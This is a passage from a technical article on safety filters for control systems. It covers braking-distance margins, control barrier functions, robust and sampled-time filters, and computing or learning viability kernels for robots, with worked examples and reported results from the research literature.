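With $v = 20$ m/s and $a = 5$ m/s², the car needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. At twice the speed it needs 160 metres.

To prove that no cleverer way of driving saves more states, define the margin $h = d - v^2/(2a)$, which is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. It changes at the rate

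$$h' = -v - \frac{v u}{a} = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{a}\right).$$

Since $u$ is at least $-a$, the bracket is never negative, so the margin never rises while the car is moving. Full braking keeps it constant. A car that starts with $h \geq 0$ and brakes fully comes to rest with $d = h \geq 0$. A car that starts with a negative margin must hit the wall, because the margin can't rise and so the car's speed can't fall below $\sqrt{-2ah}$ before it gets there, where $h$ is the starting margin. For example, a car 10 metres from the wall at 20 m/s has a margin of −30 metres and hits the wall at 17.3 m/s or faster.

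*Inevitable collision states* gave robotics its term for the states outside the kernel. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, points out that in two dimensions a robot can also swerve around a small obstacle, so the obstacle's shape matters as well as its distance. As a hard case, he gives a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a network of corridors. A crash may be unavoidable from everywhere inside the cave. If so, the region of inevitable collision also includes the states outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid entering.

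### Decisions every half second

A computer chooses an action and holds it until the next decision, $T$ seconds later. If the car doesn't stop in the meantime, its next state is

$$d^+ = d - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}uT^2, \qquad v^+ = v + uT,$$

and the refusal rule permits $u$ exactly when $d^+ \geq (v^+)^2/(2a)$. For a car at 20 m/s that decides every half second, this gives:

| Distance now | Proposed action | Distance after 0.5 s | Distance then needed | Decision |
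|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | Coast | 35 m | 40 m | Refuse |
| 45 m | Brake fully | 35.6 m | 30.6 m | Allow |
| 60 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 49.75 m | 44.1 m | Allow |

At 20 m/s and 45 metres from the wall, the gentlest permitted braking is about 2.4 m/s². Coasting at that speed is permitted only at 50 metres or more, because the car travels 10 metres in the half second before the next decision and then needs 40 metres to stop. If the computer decided ten times a second, coasting would be permitted down to 42 metres. Deciding less often doesn't change the kernel, because full braking remains available everywhere in it, but it makes the filter refuse other actions farther from the wall.

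Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, wrote a program that derives this rule automatically. In their example, a train at position $p$ must stop before a point $e$, the end of the stretch of track that the network's scheduler has cleared for it. An engineer supplies the equations of motion and two actions, accelerating at $A$ and braking at $B$, but leaves blank the conditions under which each is safe. The program fills in $e - p > v^2/(2B)$ for the states from which the train can be kept safe, and permits acceleration when

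$$e - p > vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B}.$$

The terms are the distance covered while accelerating and the distance then needed to stop. The train's control loop repeats indefinitely, and a symbolic calculation can't work through an endless loop. The program can replace the loop with a single stretch of braking because constant braking is the dominant strategy, meaning that if it doesn't save the train, nothing else will. Some systems have no dominant action and need a controller that switches between actions. For these, the program searches only for strategies with a limited number of switches, so it can miss some safe states.

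### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

If the computer decides very often, the refusal rule intervenes only at the last moment and then permits nothing except full braking. A *barrier function* makes the approach smoother. It is a function that is non-negative exactly on the chosen safe set and whose rate of fall is limited so that it never becomes negative. The margin $h$ can serve as one, with the condition

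$$h' \geq -\gamma h.$$

The constant $\gamma$ limits how quickly the car may use up its margin. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the margin may fall by at most 20 m/s when it is 20 metres and 5 m/s when it is 5 metres. It follows that $h(t) \geq h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so the margin stays positive if it starts positive. At $h = 0$, the condition becomes $h' \geq 0$, which is Nagumo's boundary condition.

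Ames, Xu and colleagues introduced this form in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) because they considered the earlier requirement, that $h' \geq 0$ everywhere in the set, too restrictive. Under that requirement, the car would have to brake fully whenever it moved towards the wall, even from a kilometre away.

Inserting the formula for $h'$ and solving for the acceleration gives, for a moving car,

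$$u \leq a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance | Margin $h$ | With $\gamma = 1$ | With $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 5 m | Brake at 3.75 m/s² or harder | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 60 m | 20 m | Coast or brake | Accelerate at up to 5 m/s² |

A car approaching at a steady 20 m/s must therefore start braking 60 metres from the wall with $\gamma = 1$ and 50 metres from it with $\gamma = 2$. Raising $\gamma$ further moves this point towards 40 metres, where only full braking can stop the car in time.

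The barrier function has to include the speed. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) note in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* that a barrier that depends only on how close an obstacle is may admit states that later lead to a collision. With $h = d$, the condition becomes $-v \geq -\gamma d$, which doesn't contain $u$ and so can't rule out any action.

Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, describe a standard remedy of applying the condition twice. They define $h_2 = d' + \gamma_1 d$ and require $h_2' \geq -\gamma_2 h_2$. If both constants are 1, the safe set contains the states with $v \leq d$, and the limit on the action is $u \leq d - 2v$. The proof assumes that the car's brakes are unlimited, but at 20 metres and 20 m/s, on the boundary of this set, the car would have to brake at 20 m/s², four times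 what its brakes can deliver.

The stopping-distance barrier avoids this problem because it includes the limit on braking. *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (Fisher and Annaswamy, 2024) derives it as $\sqrt{2ad} - v$, which is non-negative on the same set. The paper extends it to systems in which the action affects the position through any number of intermediate steps. A car whose brakes take time to build up force has one more step than the model here, because the pedal controls how fast the deceleration changes. Ames and colleagues apply the same formula to sideways motion to keep a car in its lane. The car may drift up to 0.9 metres from the centre, and the barrier subtracts from the room that remains the distance the car would still drift while steering back as sharply as allowed.

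### Making the smallest change

A filter that makes the smallest change, like the one that cut the $600 purchase to $360, solves a small optimisation problem at every decision. If the driver proposes $u_p$, the filter chooses

$$\min_u \ (u - u_p)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad -a \leq u \leq a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

Because acceleration is the only variable, the filter applies the smaller of the driver's requested acceleration and the limit. At 45 metres with $\gamma = 2$, it makes a coasting car brake at 2.5 m/s² but doesn't change the input of a driver already braking at 4 m/s². At 60 metres, it lets a driver accelerate at 2 m/s² with $\gamma = 2$, but makes the car coast with $\gamma = 1$. The problem always has a solution inside the kernel, because $h \geq 0$ there and the limit never requires more than full braking.

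For a system with several controls, such as steering and acceleration, the problem becomes a *quadratic program*, which means minimising a quadratic function under linear inequalities. Computers can solve small quadratic programs fast enough to do so at every decision. Ames and colleagues used one for simulated adaptive cruise control. The car had a target speed of 22 m/s and had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind a slower car. It reached 22 m/s while the road ahead was clear, then slowed to the speed of the car in front and kept the required gap. But in the first version it accelerated and braked beyond typical comfort limits, because the barrier did not include any limit on force. They then built a barrier that included the braking limit, as the stopping-distance formula does.

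### Holding an action for too long

The barrier condition limits $h'$ only when the computer checks it. At 60 metres from the wall with $\gamma = 2$, it permits an acceleration of 5 m/s². If the computer holds that action for half a second, the car ends up 49.4 metres from the wall at 22.5 m/s and needs 50.6 metres to stop. It has left the kernel even though the filter approved the action. The margin began to fall at the permitted rate, then fell faster as the car gained speed, and the computer didn't check again in time.

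The problem is even clearer for a parked car. When $v = 0$, the margin's rate of change is zero for every $u$, so the condition permits any acceleration. Accelerating at 5 m/s² for half a second takes 0.625 metres, so a car parked half a metre from the wall would hit it.

One solution is to check the predicted next state. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the usual condition for systems that move in steps,

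$$h(x_{k+1}) \geq (1 - \gamma)\, h(x_k),$$

where $\gamma$ is now the largest share of the margin that the system may lose in one step. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the refusal rule used in the half-second calculation, and smaller values are stricter. Brief violations can still occur between steps, as *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) warns, but not for this car. Its margin can't rise while it moves, so a margin that is non-negative at the end of a step was non-negative throughout.

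Another solution keeps the continuous condition and adds an allowance for the holding time. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) does this by estimating both the barrier's initial slope and how it will curve during the interval. *Power System CBFs* (2026) bounds how far a held command can take the system outside the safe set, and the bound shrinks at least in proportion to the interval between decisions.

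### A wet road

All these calculations assume that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². If the road is wet and the car can manage only 3 m/s², it needs 66.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but the filter still assumes 40. At 60 metres from the wall, the filter calculates a margin of 20 metres when the true margin is −6.7, and it approves further acceleration even though a crash is already unavoidable. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s when it is 40 metres from the wall and then brakes as hard as the road allows, it hits the wall at 12.6 m/s, about 45 km/h.

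The theorem is still correct in this case, but one of its assumptions is false. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used a theorem prover to check that robots deciding at intervals can always brake in time. They state that the proofs hold as long as the robot fits the model, and they show how to turn the proofs into monitors that run on the real robot. A monitor on the car could detect that the brakes are weaker than predicted, but the warning may come too late if the weakness shows only when the car brakes hard.

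A low $\gamma$ provides some protection against such errors because the filter starts braking early. On the wet road, $\gamma = 1$ is too high, because a car arriving at 20 m/s begins to slow at 60 metres, when it is already too close to stop. With $\gamma = 0.3$, it begins at about 107 metres and stops in time, because it still has enough room to stop at 3 m/s² when the filter first commands more braking than the road can provide.

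In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) tested this effect with a simulated race car. They built a filter for a friction coefficient of 1.05, then lowered the friction to 0.6 without updating the filter. The filter's barrier measured the clearance the car would keep along the best of three emergency manoeuvres: braking straight ahead, to the left or to the right. The parameter $\gamma$ limited the share of the margin that could be lost per step. They ran each version for 60 laps at each friction level.

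| Filter | Crashes with high grip | Lap time with high grip | Crashes with low grip | Lap time with low grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| $\gamma = 0.08$ | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| $\gamma = 0.55$ | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| $\gamma$ varies | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

With high grip, where the filter's assumptions held, the cautious filter made each lap a second slower and prevented no crashes. With low grip, it prevented all ten crashes that happened with the permissive filter, which also failed to finish two laps in time. The last version lowered $\gamma$ whenever the surroundings were unlike those the learned driving program was trained on. It could not sense friction, but it worked because the sharp corners that were unfamiliar to the program were also where low grip was dangerous. This may not be true on other tracks.

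A larger $\gamma$ sometimes protects better against model error. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) simulated a car that followed another over hills its model left out. The car violated its following distance by a limited amount, which was smaller when $\gamma$ was larger. Once $h$ is negative, the condition $h' \geq -\gamma h$ requires it to rise, and a larger $\gamma$ makes it rise faster. A following car can restore its distance by slowing down, but the car before the wall can't, because its margin can't rise while it is moving.

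Moon and colleagues propose two layers of safety for when a system is pushed out of its preferred safe set. In their example, an object should stay at least three metres from a reference point, and the wall is at one metre. If a disturbance pushes the object inside three metres, a second barrier, which tightens like a stiffening spring, still keeps it off the wall. Their motivating examples place no limit on acceleration, so a car with weak brakes would also need a stopping-distance calculation for the second layer.

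### Planning for the worst brakes

The robust version of the filter treats the grip of the road as a disturbance. If braking deceleration can be anywhere between 3 and 5 m/s², the filter assumes the worst case of 3 m/s². The guaranteed kernel is then $d \geq v^2/6$, and the barrier function becomes $h = d - v^2/6$.

This filter would stop the car in time on the wet road, but it also refuses actions that would be harmless on a dry one. If the car is 80 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second leaves it 69.75 metres from the wall. The robust filter refuses this because the car would then need 73.5 metres to stop with the weakest braking, though only 44.1 on a dry road. Assuming the weakest braking also lowers the highest safe speed at 60 metres from the wall from 24.5 to 19 m/s. If the designer also includes ice, with braking of 1 m/s², the car needs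 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

Other uncertainties increase the distance the car needs in the same way. If the sensors may be wrong by 1 metre in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, a car on the wet road that measures its speed as 20 m/s must measure the distance to the wall as at least 71 metres. Mitsch and colleagues proved versions of their result with both sensor errors and imprecise actuators. If the wall were a vehicle approaching at up to 5 m/s, it could cover 20 metres during the car's four-second stop on a dry road, so the car would need 60 metres. The robot in *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X* (2022) may accelerate only if it can stop before meeting any visible obstacle and before leaving the area it could see when it decided. By that rule, a driver who can see 50 metres in fog may drive at up to 22.4 m/s on a dry road and 17.3 m/s on a wet one.

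A filter can refuse fewer actions if it measures the conditions and has more than one fallback policy. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that simulates several fallback policies at each decision, using the latest information about the surroundings. Among those that stay safe over a fixed period, it picks the one that leaves the widest choice of actions. In tests that included simulated highway driving with abrupt changes in friction, it failed less often than the filters they compared it with. Its basic guarantee covers only the simulated period, unless each fallback ends in a state where it can keep the system safe forever, as when a car has stopped.

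### When no action satisfies every constraint

Suppose the road is dry and the car is 45 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s. A lorry follows 10 metres behind at the same speed and brakes at the same moment as the car, but only at 3 m/s². The car can avoid the wall by braking at 4.4 m/s² or harder, or avoid the lorry by braking more gently, but it cannot do both. The lorry will stop 56.7 metres ahead of the car's present position, so the car would have to travel at least that far to avoid being hit, and the wall is only 45 metres away.

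The state is in the kernel for each constraint separately but not in the kernel for both together, so the designer has to compute the kernel for all the constraints at once. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) describes a similar problem in filters, where each constraint can permit some action while the combined optimisation problem has no solution. A definition of safety that ignores the lorry would hide the conflict. Under Mitsch and colleagues' "passive safety", a robot is blameless if it has stopped before something hits it. Their stricter "passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid the collision.

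Some conflicts disappear if one aim is only a preference. Ames and colleagues make the desired cruising speed a *soft* constraint, which the filter may violate for a penalty, and keep the following distance as a hard constraint. Engineers sometimes soften the safety constraint too, by adding a *slack variable* that measures how far the action may violate it. The computer then always finds an answer, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the answer may be unsafe.

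A designer can also rule out conflicts between filters in advance. Fisher and Annaswamy consider systems with an upper and a lower limit on every component of the state, such as a vehicle between two walls that also has a speed limit. Their algorithm tunes the filters so that their constraints never conflict, and they prove that it finishes in a finite number of steps. The combined safe set is smaller than the set of states within all the limits, so the vehicle has to start slowing down before it reaches a limit. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves a similar result for upper and lower limits on several quantities, but without a limit on the strength of the actions.

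A filter still needs a fallback for states in which its optimisation problem has no solution, either because of a conflict or because a sudden change has put the system outside the kernel. *Physical AI* (2026) lists such a fallback among the requirements for a safety filter, and Kim and colleagues include a "contingency control" for this case. For a car facing only the wall, the obvious fallback is full braking. Full braking from 60 metres on the wet road can't prevent the collision, but it reduces the speed at impact from 20 to 6.3 m/s, which leaves a tenth of the kinetic energy.

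## Robots that compute or learn which states are safe

The viability kernel of the braking car has a short formula. Most robots' kernels have no such formula, so a computer has to find the kernel from a model of the robot or recordings of its behaviour. If the robot has finitely many states, a process of elimination finds the kernel exactly.

### The algorithm

Let $\Phi(x,u)$ be the set of states that can follow $x$ when the robot takes action $u$. It has one member if nothing disturbs the robot, and may have several otherwise. The algorithm has three steps:

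1. Start with the constraint set.
2. Delete every state that has no action whose possible successors all lie in the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

In symbols,

$$K_0 = K, \qquad K_{n+1} = \{x \in K_n \mid \exists u \in U(x):\ \Phi(x,u) \subseteq K_n\}.$$

After $n$ passes, the set contains exactly the states from which the robot can be guaranteed to stay within the constraints for $n$ more steps. For the credit card, the procedure never ends, because the upper bound approaches $7,500 without reaching it. With finitely many states, the procedure must end, because every pass except the last deletes at least one state. Tsiokos (2026) notes in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* that it needs at most as many passes as there are states. The paper uses the algorithm to test whether a simple simulated agent can keep itself going on a limited budget.

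The set that remains is the kernel, or the guaranteed kernel if there are disturbances. Every remaining state has an action that is sure to lead to another remaining state, so the set is viable and lies inside the kernel. The set also contains the whole kernel, because no pass deletes a kernel state. Each kernel state has an action whose successors all lie in the kernel, so a pass that starts with the whole kernel present deletes none of it. The whole kernel is present before the first pass, and therefore before every later one.

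With infinitely many actions, a state can remain after every pass without being viable. Suppose a robot chooses its fuel once, in any whole number of litres, and burns one litre per step. It can choose enough fuel for any given number of steps, so no pass deletes its starting state. But the fuel eventually runs out whatever amount it chooses, so that state is not viable. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that every state that remains after all the passes is viable if the constraint set is closed, the available actions form a closed and bounded set, and outcomes vary continuously with the state and the action.

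### A robot with a battery

A robot moves along a corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its battery holds up to 3 units. At each step it moves one position left or right, or waits. A charger at position 0 refills the battery whenever a step ends there. Every step that ends elsewhere uses 1 unit, even if the robot waits. The robot fails if its battery is empty away from the charger.

There are 16 combinations of position and battery. Three are failures, which leaves 13 states in the constraint set. The table shows what happens to each.

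| Battery | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| 2 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Deleted in pass 2 |
| 1 | Stays | Stays | Deleted in pass 1 | Deleted in pass 1 |
| 0 | Stays | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The first pass deletes the two states in which the robot has 1 unit left at position 2 or 3, because any step from there ends away from the charger with an empty battery. That leaves 11 states. The second pass deletes position 3 with battery 2. From there, moving left leads to position 2 with battery 1 and waiting leads to position 3 with battery 1, and the first pass has deleted both. The third pass deletes nothing, so the kernel has 10 states. They are the states in which the battery is at least equal to the position:

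$$\mathrm{Viab}(K) = \{(p, b) \mid b \geq p\}.$$

Suppose the robot is at position 1 with battery 2 and proposes to move right. The filter must refuse this move. The move itself breaks no rule, because it ends at position 2 with 1 unit left, but the robot's next step will empty the battery at position 1, 2 or 3. At position 1 with battery 1, the only permitted action is to move left. Waiting would leave the robot one step from the charger with an empty battery, so a filter that replaced every unsafe action with waiting would strand it.

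A robot that starts at the charger can therefore go no farther than position 1. A trip to position 2 and back takes four steps, and the third would empty the battery. The kernel also contains states such as position 3 with battery 3, which the robot can reach only if someone carries it there. Membership depends on what the robot can do next, not on whether it could have reached the state by itself.

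A disturbance can make the kernel much smaller. Suppose the wheels may slip, so that a move sometimes leaves the robot where it was but still uses a unit of charge. In the worst case, the robot slips at every step. The passes then cut the set from 13 states to 10, 7 and finally the 4 at the charger. The robot is not allowed to leave the charger, even if the wheels slip only once in a million steps. If the designer can assume at most one slip between visits to the charger, the robot needs only one spare unit until the slip has happened, and it can visit position 1 again. The state then has to include whether the wheels have slipped.

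### How the cost grows

The battery robot's state has two dimensions with four values each. A drone described by its position and velocity in three directions has six dimensions, all real-valued, so the computer has to divide each into steps. With 100 steps per dimension, the grid has $100^6 = 10^{12}$ cells, and storing one bit for each takes 125 gigabytes. A computer that tests ten actions per cell and makes a billion predictions a second needs almost three hours for one pass over the grid. An arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid has $10^{28}$ cells at the same resolution.

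One approach is to simplify the model and compute the safe states in advance. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) does this for miniature race cars. A detailed model of the car has six dimensions, but the paper's planner uses four: two for position, one for heading and one for a choice among preset velocities. An earlier planner picked the path that made the most progress while staying on the track for a short distance ahead, and this path often led to a state from which the car could not stay on the track. Before the race, Liniger and Lygeros computed the viability kernel, the set of states from which the car can stay on the track, and made the planner reject every path that left it. The planner then had fewer paths to consider, and early tests suggested that it needed about a tenth of the computing time.

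If a robot can't be simplified this far, engineers can instead learn an approximate kernel from data. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) credit deep reinforcement learning with extending control to high-dimensional systems, but warn that strict safety requirements are often hard to meet with models built purely from data.

### When a grid labels unsafe states safe

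Using a grid also causes errors. The computed successor of a grid point rarely falls on another grid point, so the algorithm has to shift it or allow some tolerance. Saint-Pierre's algorithm enlarges the set of successors until it contains at least one grid point. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) notes that the result generally includes states outside the kernel, though fewer as the grid gets finer.

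In the credit card example, rounding can make the computer overestimate the largest safe debt, which is $7,500. With a grid point every $100, a debt of $8,000 grows to $8,010 in a month even with the maximum repayment. The computer rounds this back to $8,000, so the debt appears to stay there forever. The same happens at every grid point where the debt grows by less than $50 a month, so the computer labels debts up to $9,900 safe.

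Liniger and Lygeros avoid the error by treating it as a disturbance. A grid point counts as safe only if the car has a suitable action for every state in the surrounding cell. Because the car can measure its own position, it may choose its action after learning where in the cell it is. In their simulations and experiments, this stricter kernel made the cars drive more safely and slightly more slowly.

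Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, simulate each action from the centre of each cell and bound the error this introduces for the cell's other states. If one step can increase the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$, every state in the cell ends within $L$ times the cell's radius of the simulated result. Every cell that this region touches is a possible successor.

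The method computes two safety margins for each cell. The lower one assumes that the worst of the possible successors always occurs, and the upper one assumes the best. If the lower margin is positive, the whole cell is safe. If the upper margin is zero or negative, the whole cell is unsafe. The method splits the remaining cells in half and tries again. For the credit card, $L$ is 1.02, and the results are:

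| Cell width | Rounding labels safe up to | Certainly safe up to | Certainly unsafe above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $9,900 | $7,450 | No such debts found |
| $10 | $7,740 | $7,495 | $8,005 |
| $1 | $7,524 | $7,499.50 | $7,550.50 |

A coarse grid now leaves many states undecided, but it never labels an unsafe state safe. A filter can treat the undecided states as unsafe.

Tabbara and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that moves at constant speed, turns gradually and has to avoid a round obstacle. Of 1,728,000 cells, the method certified 973,616 as safe and 464,032 as unsafe, and left 17% undecided. They then simulated 1,000 steps from a random state in each safe cell, and no run failed. When the vehicle also had to reach a target, the method decided between 88% and 98% of the state space for systems with two to four dimensions, in five to 32 minutes. For a five-dimensional model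 of a bicycle, it decided only 11.5% before the computer ran out of its 18 gigabytes of memory. The guarantee requires equations of motion and a valid value of $L$. A state certified as unsafe is only known to be unsafe for a system limited to the few actions the computer tried.

### Learning the kernel from recordings

Wang and Zhang's method needs neither a grid nor equations of motion. It is a form of *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns how to earn rewards by studying a fixed set of recordings, without trying out actions on the robot. Each recorded step contains a state, the action taken, the next state and any violation.

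The method imitates the passes of the exact algorithm. In each pass, it labels a recorded step 1 if it caused no violation and ended in a state that survived the previous pass, and 0 otherwise. A neural network learns to predict the label from the state. Its output estimates the share of recorded actions in that state that were labeled 1. The method deletes the state if this share is below a threshold, normally 10%.

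The exact algorithm keeps a state if any available action works, but recordings contain only the actions someone tried. If the recorded battery robot never turned back at position 2 with battery 2, the method would delete that state, although turning back is safe. It would then delete position 3 with battery 3, because the only way home leads through the deleted state. The method never restores a wrongly deleted state, but a later pass can still remove one that was wrongly kept. Wang and Zhang therefore prevent pass $n$ from deleting a recorded state if the recording continues from there for $n$ steps without a violation.

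The passes stop once the share of surviving test states hardly changes. Two further networks then learn to predict whether an action in a given state leads to a surviving state. When the robot operates, a policy that imitates good recordings proposes an action, and the filter accepts it if both networks score it at 0.99 or higher. Otherwise the filter considers the proposed action and nine variations on it, and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. This fallback is a weak point because the chosen action does not have to pass the safety test and can even be the one the filter just rejected.

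Wang and Zhang prove a guarantee for the learned set. Let $C$ be a region in which at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded actions keep the robot in $C$ without a violation. Suppose that the network's estimates are never too low by more than $\varepsilon_-$ or too high by more than $\varepsilon_+$, and that the threshold $p_{\min}$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_+ < p_{\min} \leq \alpha - \varepsilon_-.$$

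After infinitely many passes, the learned set then contains all of $C$ and lies inside the true kernel. The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

Safety depends on $\varepsilon_+$. If failure is unavoidable from a state, the true share eventually falls to zero, because no action leads to a surviving state. If the network estimates 12%, the state passes a threshold of 10% and stays in the set. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the network never overestimates by that much in any state that survived the previous pass. Nobody can check this assumption for states missing from the recordings.

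Wang and Zhang first tested the method on a simulated car much like the one Tabbara and colleagues used, with 200,000 recorded steps. They compared it with FISOR, which also learns from recordings, and FVI, a learning method that uses the car's equations of motion. Both discount the future, meaning they give later events less weight. A collision far in the future therefore changes the computed value only slightly, so a small error in the network can change whether a state is classified as safe. Wang and Zhang's method uses labels of 0 and 1, which don't shrink when the collision is further off.

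| Method | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

Wang and Zhang's method had the fewest errors overall, but it did worst on the errors in the first column, which matter most for a safety filter. That figure would have approached zero if the theorem's conditions had held exactly. Part of the error may come from the reference solution, which was itself computed on a grid.

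They then ran 17 standard simulated tasks. In eight, a ball, a car, a drone or a four-legged robot had to run along a corridor or move in circles within a safe region. The other nine were driving tasks with different roads and amounts of traffic, in which collisions and leaving the road incurred a cost. The six baselines were BCQL and CPQ, which penalise costly actions during training; CDT, a sequence model that receives a target reward and a target cost; LSPC and GSCO, which restrict a generative model of the recorded actions; and FISOR. In the table, a cost of 1 is the permitted limit, equal to 10 units of accumulated cost per run.

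| Method | Tasks within the limit | Robot tasks: reward | Robot tasks: cost | Driving: reward | Driving: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQL | 2 of 17 | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.64 | 4.37 |
| CPQ | 13 of 17 | 0.33 | 3.10 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| CDT | 6 of 17 | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| FISOR | 16 of 17 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| LSPC | 9 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| GSCO | 17 of 17 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
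| Wang and Zhang | 17 of 17 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

GSCO was the only other method that stayed within the limit on every task, and it earned less reward, especially in driving. These figures are average costs. Wang and Zhang do not report the share of runs with a violation, which would be the natural measure for a rule meant to prevent every violation. Their method's average cost was above zero on 12 of the 17 tasks, so some runs broke a rule.

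Removing parts of the system showed what the filter contributed. The imitating policy alone earned the most reward on the robot tasks, but its cost came close to the limit. Always taking the action with the lowest predicted cost earned much less reward than the full system and had a higher cost. A stricter threshold for keeping states did not always lower the cost. In the drone's circling task, raising the threshold from 0.5% to 20% cut the cost substantially, but at 30% the cost rose again.

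### Learning by trial and error

A robot without suitable recordings has to collect its own data, and it can fail while doing so. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by training the filter inside a learned model of the robot. The model consists of several networks and is probably unreliable where their predictions disagree. During training, entering such a region counts as a failure, like a fall, so the filter keeps the real robot where the model is reliable. As the robot gathers data, the reliable region grows and the filter refuses fewer actions.

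Eisele and colleagues aim for a high probability of staying safe over a limited number of steps, rather than a guarantee of safety forever. Their model allows disturbances of any size, which can shrink the guaranteed kernel to almost nothing, as happened with the battery robot with slipping wheels. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole and of a two-legged walker, their method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established methods. Its safety on a real robot would depend on how accurate the model is in the regions it treats as reliable.

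Other methods train the policy and the safety estimate together. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy against an adversary that chooses the disturbances. They prove that, with finitely many states, learning converges to a policy that stays safe at all times. Their experiments used neural networks instead of exact tables of values, and violations were close to zero. *FAITH* (2026) reports that a learned filter also works with a policy it was not trained with. When a new policy was trained through the fixed filter, the safety rates in two simulated environments were 99.98% and 100%.

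A program can also learn to keep away from danger without computing a kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies *entropy regularisation*, a common technique that rewards a policy for choosing its actions more randomly. A safe policy can vary its choice only among viable actions. At position 1, the battery robot has two viable actions with battery 2 but only one with battery 1, so it can earn more of the reward for randomness by keeping its battery fuller. In simulations of a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, policies trained with a larger reward for randomness withstood more noise in their actions, although the hopper moved more slowly and sometimes stood still. The paper shows this robustness only by experiment, but it proves that a large enough penalty for failure makes the policy's most likely action safe everywhere in the kernel. The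 penalty may have to be enormous if failure comes long after it has become unavoidable. For example, a cardholder who owes $8,000 exceeds the limit in the 82nd month, and a program that discounts the future by 5% a month gives a penalty at that time only 1.5% of its weight.

### Keeping a robot arm where its policy works

Robot arms often learn a policy, a rule that chooses each movement from camera images, by imitating human demonstrations. The policy can fail on unfamiliar images. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) presents a filter, based on Nagumo's condition, that keeps the arm in positions where the policy is likely to work. Their aim is an "execution guarantee", meaning that a policy started in one of these positions achieves its highest possible success rate.

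The state is the position and orientation of the robot's hand, which carries the camera. The filter gives each state two scores between 0 and 1. The visibility score is highest when the goal is in the middle of the image and zero when it is out of view. For the recognition score, the filter uses a three-dimensional model of the scene, built from the demonstration images, to render what the camera would see from the new position. The policy's own vision network processes this image, and the score falls as the network's output moves away from its outputs for the demonstrations. The function $h$ is the product of the two scores. At each step, the filter makes the smallest change to the proposed movement that satisfies a barrier condition on $h$.

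Nagumo's condition is easy to satisfy here because the model assumes the controller can immediately move the hand in any direction. At every point on a smooth boundary, some available velocity therefore points inward, so any region with such a boundary is controlled invariant, whether or not the policy works there. The braking car lacked this freedom because its pedals changed its position only through its speed. For the arm, the theorem shows that the filter can keep the hand in the region, but the claim that the policy will then succeed depends on the two scores.

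The guarantee also doesn't follow from the formulas as printed. Because $h$ is a product of two scores between 0 and 1, it is never negative, so the set where $h \geq 0$ contains every position that the scores cover. Excluding any of them requires a threshold, such as $h - 0.1 \geq 0$. The printed condition on the movement $u$, $\nabla h \cdot u \leq \alpha h$, limits how fast $h$ may rise, but keeping the hand inside the set requires a limit on how fast $h$ may fall, $\nabla h \cdot u \geq -\alpha h$. The experiments may have used corrected versions.

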